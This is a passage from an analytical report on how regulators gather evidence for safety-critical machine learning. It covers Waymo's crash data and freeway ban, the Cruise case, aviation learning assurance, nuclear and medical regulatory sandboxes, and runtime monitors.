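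The baseline is also a poor match. The figure of 1.09 includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving on city streets. It also counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatalities. The company instead cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

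### Waymo's crash data

Injuries are common enough to compare directly. The table gives Waymo's results to June 2026, in vehicles involved in crashes per million miles. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes that the published figures imply (183, 80 and 3), and assume that the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
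|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo counts its crashes using reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Analysts then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and raise the number of human injury crashes because about 32 per cent are never reported to the police.

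Analysts also have to use the same unit for a fleet and for the national figures it is compared with. American figures for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet records a crash whenever one of its own vehicles is involved, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look worse than it is.

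The ranges in the table do not include the uncertainty in the correction for unreported injuries. Without that correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and the reduction falls from 82 to 74 per cent, so a large reduction remains. The benchmark's effect is clearer when cities are compared. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and the 65 per cent reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflects differences between human drivers more than differences between Waymo's cars.

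Results also vary by crash type. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with vehicles crossing or turning at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, used the same method for the first 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

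Waymo pools results from all its software releases, although each new version is in some respects a different system. It argues that a separate process approves each release, and that the record in service shows whether this process works. Injury crashes are common enough to allow a check on each version as well. If a new release is as good as the average so far, two million miles would give it about an 85 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, but the check would come only after the release had entered service, and it could not cover deaths, which are too rare.

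### Outside analyses and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

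In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent, compared with Waymo's 90 per cent. At least two differences in method may contribute to the gap. IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes, not just those with injuries, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busiest parts of the city. A regulator could ask Waymo for the San Francisco result with and without the weighting. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

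Driverless cars often carry nobody, which also gives them an advantage unrelated to driving skill. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises their figure to 44 per cent, which removes about 42 per cent of the gap. These percentages describe the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that its counts include injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag deployments, also 82 per cent, supports this reply.

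Jang's analysis also shows how much the evidence depends on the operators' descriptions. Jang had a language model read the written accounts and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Operators tow their cars even after minor damage, so counting tows exaggerates the severity of their crashes. Regulators would do better to rely on recorded injuries and airbag deployments than on narratives or tows.

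Others object to using the average human driver as the baseline. Fitzgerald (2026), in Streetsblog USA, considers it too low a bar and cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit passengers. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it sought a benchmark reflecting "a nominal safe driver's behavior". Waymo still uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a model in simulation, but says nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models.

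A crash rate per mile leaves out harm that driverless cars cause without crashing. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that disabled the traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The staff who could have guided the cars remotely were overloaded.

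### The freeway bar of November 2026

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reported warnings from Waymo staff that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets. The 82 per cent figure gives no evidence on either concern, because the comparison excludes freeways.

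On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began to return to freeways on 29 July. Then, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market the same day.

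Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had entered closed lanes 11 times since 1 October. Three of these incidents happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating domain to keep cars away from closures. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) states that they covered all 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed that update. The other concerned closed lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

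Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these events add nothing to its crash rate. The DMV was judging the danger to construction crews, who work on foot in those lanes and expect no traffic there. An average crash rate can hide such a danger even after people get hurt. If one mile in 100,000 ran past a closed lane and the car injured somebody on one in ten of those miles, that would add one injury crash per million miles to Waymo's 0.67. The total of 1.67 would still be 56 per cent below the human benchmark, even though the car would be too dangerous to drive near construction crews.

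Waymo calls the episodes before California barred it from freeways "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. Waymo also cites RAND research suggesting that deploying cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. To apply that argument to freeways, Waymo would need a freeway crash rate, which its published comparison does not include.

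The failed repair also counted against Waymo. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November events followed corrective action and an earlier restriction. Waymo had also updated its software in late 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the recorded violations came after the update. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs applies here, since only experience after a change can show that it worked.

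The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The evidence should therefore be measured in encounters with closures rather than miles. If the cars encountered 299 varied closures and entered none, the record would support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Waymo can collect some of this evidence now, because it still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

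### The Cruise case

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

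The initial collision was the kind of event that crash statistics record. The person was then dragged because the software, which had not detected that somebody was under the car, carried out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. The dispute over disclosure also damaged the evidence, because a regulator that depends on a company's reports has little else to judge by once it stops trusting them.

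### What approval regimes ask for

No American authority approves driving software before it enters service. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly concern the vehicle and its equipment. NHTSA then relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) describes a letter in which the agency told the industry that driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The federal government has announced that it is developing requirements for how such vehicles behave.

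States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, so its permits follow the stages of evidence. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a fleet's operation and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, Freedom Bunker reports. The freeway order was a targeted restriction of this kind and did not affect the better-supported service on city streets, whereas Cruise had lost its driverless permits altogether.

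The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries outside the United States apply. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety process and documents, and either the authority or a technical service tests the car on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must also monitor the system in service and report safety-critical events. A draft of a broader regulation on automated driving went forward in January 2026 for a vote that June by the UN's vehicle-regulation forum. The draft combines a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with physical tests and reporting in service. It also calls for manufacturers who rely on simulation to show their simulator is credible.

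Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally before it may do so. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the human average used in Waymo's published comparison. It is also harder to measure, because police records do not separate the miles of careful drivers from the rest. An authorised company stays responsible for how its vehicles drive, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Ministers planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole regime into force in the second half of 2027.

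All these regimes rely on evidence from service, because tests before approval cannot measure rare harms. American reporting is a poor source of this evidence because, as IIHS points out, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Its researchers could count 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either. Similarly, 11 entries into closed lanes could mean that the cars fail at one closure in ten or one in a thousand, depending on how many they passed correctly.

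## Demonstrator projects and regulatory sandboxes

Makers of landing systems and reactor equipment have to convince a regulator before anyone depends on the product, but often nobody has agreed what evidence would be convincing. Demonstrators and regulatory sandboxes are two ways to work out in advance what evidence is needed. By contrast, Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when California found out how they behaved near closed freeway lanes.

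In a demonstrator, engineers build a component and try to assure it. In a sandbox, developers and regulators examine whether an argument for a proposed use could satisfy the regulator, sometimes without running any software. In a demonstrator for the crane, engineers would hang the cameras over a test yard, move loads past dummies and try to write a safety case from the results. This could prove a claim false, for example if the cameras missed a dummy. In a sandbox, the supplier, the site operator and ONR's inspectors would go through a draft safety case and ask what evidence each claim needs and whether anybody could collect it. They might find that nobody could support a claim as worded, and discovering this before the cameras are built would cost much less.

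### Landing aircraft with a neural network

Aircraft software standards rely on tracing requirements through to code, and machine learning breaks that chain. They also expect tests to exercise all the code, a check known as structural coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this check is useless for a neural network, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree and a single test therefore achieves 100 per cent coverage. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a workable replacement.

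The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began joint projects with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, in 2020. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that the first project used a system for visual landing guidance and the second used a system that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the second project in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Six of them worked for EASA and seven for Daedalean.

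The projects developed an approach that EASA calls learning assurance. It covers the planned steps by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the model, which makes a W:

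1. Engineers specify what the network must do and the operating domain in which it must do it.
2. They collect and label data for that domain, check the data for gaps and errors, and set some aside for testing.
3. They train the model on the ground and keep records that let an auditor trace how each version arose.
4. They freeze the model and test its performance and robustness on the data set aside.
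5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's own computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the converted model inside the complete system, against the system's original requirements.

The fifth step has no real counterpart in a benchmark. Developers train models on powerful computers with tools unsuitable for avionics, and small differences between the training computers and the avionics can change a model's answers. A laboratory score therefore does not automatically apply to the version that flies.

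The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then ran a joint project with Daedalean to test whether the European W-shaped process could meet the intent of the FAA's own certification rules. The project also assessed a camera-based landing aid as a backup to other navigation equipment, which the partners regarded as a low-risk first use. In 2022 the FAA published the project's report on neural-network landing guidance for small aircraft, and Daedalean says the work included flight tests. According to Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, the FAA wanted experience with a specific example to inform its policy.

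### From demonstrators to rules

AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reports that findings from both European projects fed into EASA's proposed guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the software only assists a person. The second edition of the guidance, published in March 2024, added Level 2, in which people and software work as a team. EASA has left Level 3, advanced automation, for later.

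EASA's guidance sets numbered objectives for learning assurance. To meet one of them, applicants need to give a quantified limit on how much a model's performance could change on new data. EASA expects them to combine extensive testing on varied data with theoretical analysis, but applicants had no settled method for producing the limit. The MLEAP research project has been investigating practical methods and assessing whether the available verification tools are good enough. EASA published the objective while research into ways of meeting it continued, and applicants have to negotiate the method case by case.

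Under its first guidance, EASA will accept only models that developers train on labelled data before service, and only in items below levels A and B. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

The FAA started from products instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder.

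The Collins case is a less demanding test than it may seem, because the network replaces an existing algorithm. Testers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input and run as many cases as they like, whereas no algorithm can supply the right answer for a runway seen through haze. The case shows that the paperwork can be completed, but not how to deal with an incomplete specification, a problem that remains for the landing projects.

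A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is trying to bring the two approaches together in one standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft uses the W-shaped process and would cover only levels C and D in its first edition, then scheduled for mid-2026. The regulators have different worries about it. EASA needs the standard in time for its own rulemaking under the EU's AI Act. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence about the deployed model itself, including:

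- its expected error, and the statistical confidence in that figure;
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly;
- how it behaves on inputs from outside its operating domain;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

This disagreement resembles the two legs of Britain's test for computer-based safety systems, which are production excellence and independent checking. Learning assurance mainly belongs to the first, while the FAA's list is closer to what an independent team could check. Machine learning weakens both legs, so an applicant who offers only one has a poor case.

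In 2025 EASA was handling several applications under conditions written for each product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it to issue its first formal approvals by the end of that year. The FAA's agreement with Collins covers how to show compliance for one advisory function. Six years after the first landing project, neither route yet covers a network whose failure could directly cause a crash.

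### The University of York's 22 demonstrators

The largest collection of demonstrators outside aviation comes from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, which Lloyd's Register Foundation supports. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025), by three York researchers, reviews all 22 demonstrators. Seven were in health and social care, four in road transport, three in shipping, two each in manufacturing and aviation, and one each in mining, space, farming and quarrying.

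Some projects followed the stages regulators would want. One team tested drones for inspecting mines in simulation and in a laboratory, then flew them in Boulby Mine in North Yorkshire. A team working on space systems studied how to assure software that detects wildfires on board small satellites, to support emergency crews on the ground. Other projects built nothing. For example, a Swansea University project examined the law on uncrewed ships and the legal position of the people who control them from shore. A regulator who hears that a use "has a demonstrator" should therefore ask what the team built and what it measured. The York review compares methods but gives no failure rate for any of the projects.

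Its main finding is that only one project, on ambulance calls, applied a method for studying the whole working environment, including the people and equipment around the software. The team prepared software already piloted in Copenhagen for the Welsh Ambulance Service to use. They used observations and interviews to record the staff, tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation that the software would join, and based their recommendations on what they found. A project on fruit-picking robots gave each hazard a severity score, but the reviewers could not tell whether the team had considered the rest of the farm.

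Preston and colleagues are developing a human-centred assurance method, so they had a reason to look for this gap, but it is still plausible. A demonstrator for the crane could carefully measure how many dummies the system missed, yet not show that riggers, annoyed by needless stops, had started to stand where the cameras could not see them.

The programme's most useful product for regulators may be its researchers' procedure for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. Several demonstrators applied it, and participants in ONR's second AI sandbox learned it in a workshop before discussing their own proposals.

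### How a nuclear sandbox works

ONR and the Environment Agency ran their first AI sandbox in 2023. They had planned three workshops that would examine a safety case in steadily greater detail, but realised that a serious problem might then emerge only at the end. They chose to look at the whole case early and spend the remaining time on its weakest parts. The process has five steps:

1. Problem statement: the participants agree on a short description of the proposed use, its benefits and hazards, and what makes it difficult.
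2. Mock assurance case: specialists draft the skeleton of a safety case. Its main claims are that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will go on meeting them.
3. Sprint workshop: regulators and industry challenge both documents and choose the topics that most threaten the case.
4. Deep dives: smaller groups take each topic and ask what evidence would support the claims, whether it is likely to exist, and whether anything would prevent deployment.
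5. Report: the regulators publish what the participants learned.

The mock case gives participants specific claims to challenge. The claim that "the system will go on meeting its requirements" quickly leads them to discuss ageing lamps, new work clothes and who checks for such changes, whereas asking "Is the camera safe?" invites general opinions.

The regulators consulted the Civil Aviation Authority, which had been running sandboxes for three years. It told them to expect applications to fail, as many in its own sandboxes did. It valued the process for exposing problems quickly.

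### The 2023 pilot

The first proposal in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* was a model that helps to detect defects in a plant's structures. It could act as an adviser that suggests extra inspections, or as a supervisor that decides which inspections are unnecessary. These roles need very different evidence, because an unnecessary extra inspection wastes an inspector's time, but wrongly cancelling an inspection could leave a crack undetected.

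The participants favoured starting with advice on equipment of no safety significance, and running the model alongside existing methods. They doubted that developers could train it to recognise a failed camera or lamp, so they wanted conventional equipment to detect those failures. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument in a safety case for structures with the highest safety significance.

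The second proposal was a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox, work that technicians now do by hand. In one version a person moves the robot's arms remotely, and the AI resists dangerous movements. In the other the AI carries out the task while a person supervises. The main hazard is that an arm breaks the containment.

The most useful result was the participants' conclusion that, to justify autonomous operation, designers should replace the glovebox with a containment that can withstand every force the arm could exert in a fault. Structural engineers know how to show that a containment is strong enough, and their argument holds however badly the AI behaves. The dutyholder would still need arguments about other hazards, such as the robot mishandling the material, but would no longer have to show that a neural network never makes the arm push too hard.

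Participants in the pilot also thought that a model that keeps learning in service might challenge ONR's guidance on two licence conditions, covering plant modifications and operating instructions, because the model changes continually. They recommended freezing models and controlling every change. They noted that factory tests may not represent the lighting and temperature on site, so some acceptance tests would have to move to the plant.

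### Weld radiographs and nuclear waste, 2025–26

The second UK project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with money from a government fund for AI regulation. ONR brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations. They examined proposals from four dutyholders: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. The table gives the three main designs as ONR describes them.

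| Proposed use | What the model does | What checks the model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | Separates clear films from defective ones, then grades the defects | A radiographer reviews films with serious defects and a sample of the others | 90% detection of serious defects at 95% confidence |
| Waste sludge | Films falling drops and estimates how runny the sludge is | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage skip | At least two drops right in every set of three |
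| Mixed solid waste | Picks out particular items for sorting | A gamma detector confirms that those items are radioactive | No items in the wrong category, as with manual sorting |

The weld target is the industry's existing standard, which a model would meet by detecting 29 defects without a miss. The radiographer's review of cleared films is a weak check on the model. If 1,000 welds have serious defects and the model detects exactly 90 per cent of them, it clears the other 100. A radiographer who reviews one cleared film in 20 would see only about five of those. The reviews might show that the model is getting worse, but they would not catch most of the misses. The developers had also trained and tested their models without any images of normal welds, so those tests cannot show how often the system would send a sound weld for needless review.

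For the sludge, a model that is correct on about 80 per cent of single drops would get at least two right in about 90 per cent of sets, if its errors were independent. To do so in 99 per cent of sets, it would need to be correct on about 94 per cent of drops. The drops in a set come from the same sludge, under the same camera, so the errors would probably cluster and the share of sets with at least two right would be lower.

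The sorting proposal has the widest gap between target and performance. People sorting by hand, with gamma checks, currently put nothing in the wrong category, while the model detects about 80 per cent of the items it should. If the gamma detector checks only the items the model picks out, it can correct false alarms but not misses. Safety then depends on where the missed items go. Leaving them with the more hazardous waste costs money, but sending them to the less hazardous stream is the error the dutyholder must prevent.

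The general findings, which ONR grouped under six themes, include these:

- Scarce defect data. Bad welds are as hard to come by as real cracks, so developers should decide at the start whether data from other uses or synthetic images are acceptable.
- Competence. Dutyholders and regulators both need people who understand AI and people who understand the particular use. Few in the nuclear sector can yet judge a supplier's model, and suppliers may withhold training data as intellectual property.
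- Monitoring. Operators have to watch for gradual shifts in the input data as well as for faults.
- Change. Not every change requires complete revalidation, so dutyholders need a way to assess which earlier claims each change affects.

Such an assessment may show that earlier tests remain valid after the operator gets a new display, but not after developers retrain the model.

ONR also suggested that dutyholders start with strict controls around a new system and relax them as records of false alarms and misses accumulate. This only works if the designers allow for the controls to be relaxed. The record of misses also builds slowly, because somebody has to independently check the items the model cleared.

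### RegLab and the AI Airlock

*International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) describes how the 2023 British pilot led to an international trial and then to RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that runs from March 2025 to September 2027. About 30 regulators, operators and developers met in Toronto in October 2025 for RegLab's first deep dive, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors live data from a power station and reports anomalies.

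The main conclusion of OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* is that explanations of a model's output help to justify it but are not enough where the safety consequences are high, and other layers of protection have to remain. The participants tested this on a demanding case, in which an operator uses AI to justify running a reactor closer to its limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model. They also raised the concern that if regulators can see live plant data, legal responsibility for acting on it might shift towards the regulators, a problem that software testing would not reveal.

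RegLab and the British nuclear sandboxes worked mainly by discussion. The AI Airlock, run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also holds workshops, but it evaluates real products in computer-based tests and silent hospital trials as well, which makes it partly a demonstrator.

Forty developers applied to the pilot, which ended in March 2025. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes four that completed it. One product answers medical questions by looking up official treatment guidelines. It invented no information in its answers to 436 questions, whereas a model without the look-up step did so 23 times. This result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the product would invent information in at most 0.7 per cent of answers to similar questions. Another project monitored AI software on 180 reports at two hospitals and found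 that staff at one of them relied on it too heavily. A workshop might have predicted over-reliance in general, but not which hospital it would affect. Fatigue, time pressure and inexperience contributed to the problem.

The second phase of the AI Airlock sandbox took seven products from 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) includes a test of software that writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The developer had added one safeguard to remove invented content and another to stop users from manipulating the software into tasks outside its purpose. Both worked in computer-based tests. In real use the first still worked, but the second made no significant difference because doctors were not trying to manipulate the software. Even with safeguards running, about 20 per cent of real notes contained material outside the product's stated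 purpose, compared with 39 per cent without them, which the developer would not have learned from a mock safety case.

### Capture, easy cases and satisfied participants

ONR's main conclusion from 2025–26 was that it had found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a modest finding, because few proposals could be fundamentally incompatible with goal-setting rules. ONR added that whether the systems can meet safety requirements depends on their detailed design. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team would assess any real application.

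ONR was less careful in its May 2026 announcement, where it claimed that by looking beyond industry's first proposals the project had demonstrated that "a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely". Seven months of workshops can only suggest that somebody might be able to build a safety case.

Such optimism adds to the worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. ONR's bid for the money, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), lists faster deployment as its first aim and also promises to help change attitudes to innovation, "particularly risk aversion". Published estimates put the potential savings from the sludge proposal alone at £100 million to £500 million. Because government grants arrive on their own timetable, ONR is now considering letting industry fund future sandboxes.

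Regulatory capture need not involve money, since inspectors who have spent months improving a proposal may find it hard to reject. In the 2023 pilot, an industry forum paid the consultancy Adelard to draft the mock safety cases and chair the discussions, although Adelard had also advised ONR on how to regulate AI. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, and the regulators thought it helped, but it meant that one firm's view of a good argument influenced both sides. In aviation, a company that hoped to sell neural networks helped write the concepts that EASA later turned into guidance. However, the FAA tried the process separately and an international committee is rewriting it, so others have had the chance to object.

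The separate assessment team is ONR's main safeguard, and the bid commits the project not to undermine independent assessment. Separating the teams protects against personal loyalty more than against shared assumptions, because ONR also wants to spread the lessons among its inspectors and is writing a handbook. The assessors could accept the sandbox's conclusions before they start. ONR could reduce this risk by having them read a dutyholder's safety case and record their questions before they see the sandbox's findings on it.

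Publication is a further safeguard because it lets outsiders check the reasoning. The table above relies on details that ONR published, including the fact that images of normal welds were missing. Other regulators took part, including the Health and Safety Executive, which does not benefit from a nuclear programme running on time.

The choice of cases limits what the sandboxes can show. Industry proposes the cases, and in 2025–26 all of them used frozen models trained on labelled data to do a single task. Continuous learning, which had seemed to challenge licence conditions in 2023, was outside the project's scope. ONR acknowledges that machine learning did not play a significant role in some proposals, so other steps partly covered its failures. In the pilot, participants had moved the hardest part of the structural proposal, which used AI to predict how long components would last, to a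 separate workshop.

However, participants in both projects made some proposals harder. They rejected the first version of the glovebox as too simple, and in 2025–26 they explored more ambitious uses than industry had suggested. Adelard's route map also recommends starting with simple uses, but problems arise when somebody cites the result for a different kind of system. No nuclear proposal has failed in either sandbox, in contrast with the Civil Aviation Authority's experience, so the exercises give little information about where the limits lie.

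Judgements of success come largely from those who took part. The 2023 regulators reported "very positive feedback" and planned to follow long-term effects with a survey of stakeholders. RegLab's participants called its structure logical and inclusive. The MHRA improved on this by hiring a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the Airlock's second phase, but the evidence still came mostly from interviews, surveys and observation of the sessions. Some participants told Woodnewton that the workshops were too theoretical or were dominated by people with regulatory expertise. Technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing. The most consistent complaint was that clear guidance had not yet followed.

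### Whether sandboxes change later decisions

None of these evaluations follows a proposal from a sandbox to a real regulatory decision and compares it with a proposal that did not go through a sandbox. The evidence that sandboxes affect decisions is therefore indirect.

The aviation demonstrators have the best record, because their influence can be traced in documents. Learning assurance passed from two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean into EASA's guidance, and then into the draft industry standard. However, EASA might have written similar guidance without Daedalean, and guidance is still a step short of approval.

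The 2023 nuclear pilot contributed to a 2024 joint paper on AI principles by the British, American and Canadian regulators, to RegLab and to the second sandbox. Most of these are further discussions. The Airlock is at a similar stage. Its pilot recommended new guidance on several topics, and its second phase recommended more. The MHRA describes turning the findings into lasting change as a defining challenge for the third phase, which is funded for three years from April 2026. Stakeholders told Woodnewton that the programme's credibility would depend on showing regulatory impact.

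A sandbox could improve decisions without making approvals more common. For example, if the glovebox's developers abandoned a design that relied on the AI never pushing too hard, ONR would not see the unsafe application, and counting approvals would miss the benefit. A fair study would therefore have to include proposals that developers withdrew or redesigned. It could also compare the questions that assessors raise about a real application with those the sandbox predicted. Evidence against the method would include assessors raising many serious questions that the deep dives had missed, or raising no questions of their own.

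ONR plans to review its project with the dutyholders in early 2027. There are too few proposals to calculate a meaningful success rate, but the review can establish whether the weld developers have since tested their models on sound welds and whether the sorting system has improved on 80 per cent. If a dutyholder has submitted a safety case by then, the assessors' first list of questions would be the most direct evidence yet of whether the sandbox prepared anyone for a real regulatory decision.

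## Monitors, uncertainty estimates and formal verification

Participants in the 2023 nuclear sandbox found that if a glovebox could withstand any push, its designers would not have to prove that a neural network never pushes too hard. Engineers can also make a safety case depend less on the model by adding equipment that checks it, estimating how much to trust each of its answers, or proving mathematically that it cannot make certain errors. These methods also need evidence, because a check that fails at the same moments as the model does not make the system safer.

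### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system during operation and blocks or overrides unsafe outputs. Nuclear plant protection systems use the same idea, and most trading venues have controls to prevent extreme price movements. The monitor is usually much simpler than the model, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. Bloomfield and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the monitor, because the safety case requires more confidence in the monitor than in the model.

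Adelard sorts monitors by what they watch:

| Monitor | What it watches | Example for the crane | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Operating conditions and the model's inputs | A light sensor stops automatic lifting at dusk | No simple sensor exists for some conditions, such as unfamiliar clothing |
| Health | The model's internal state or the stability of its answers | The load stops if small changes to an image change the answer | It usually depends on the model it is judging |
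| Behaviour | The model's outputs | A limiter refuses any command to move the load faster than half a metre a second | It accepts any wrong output within the limit |

If the model fails with probability p and the monitor catches a share c of those failures, the remaining risk is p(1 − c). If the crane's network fails on 1 per cent of demands and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures, the system fails on 0.1 per cent of demands. But suppose the supplier measured the 90 per cent by feeding the monitor blank frames and impossible coordinates, while the network's real failures happen in fog, which also confuses the monitor. If the monitor catches only half of those failures, the system fails on 0.5 per cent of demands, five times the claimed rate.

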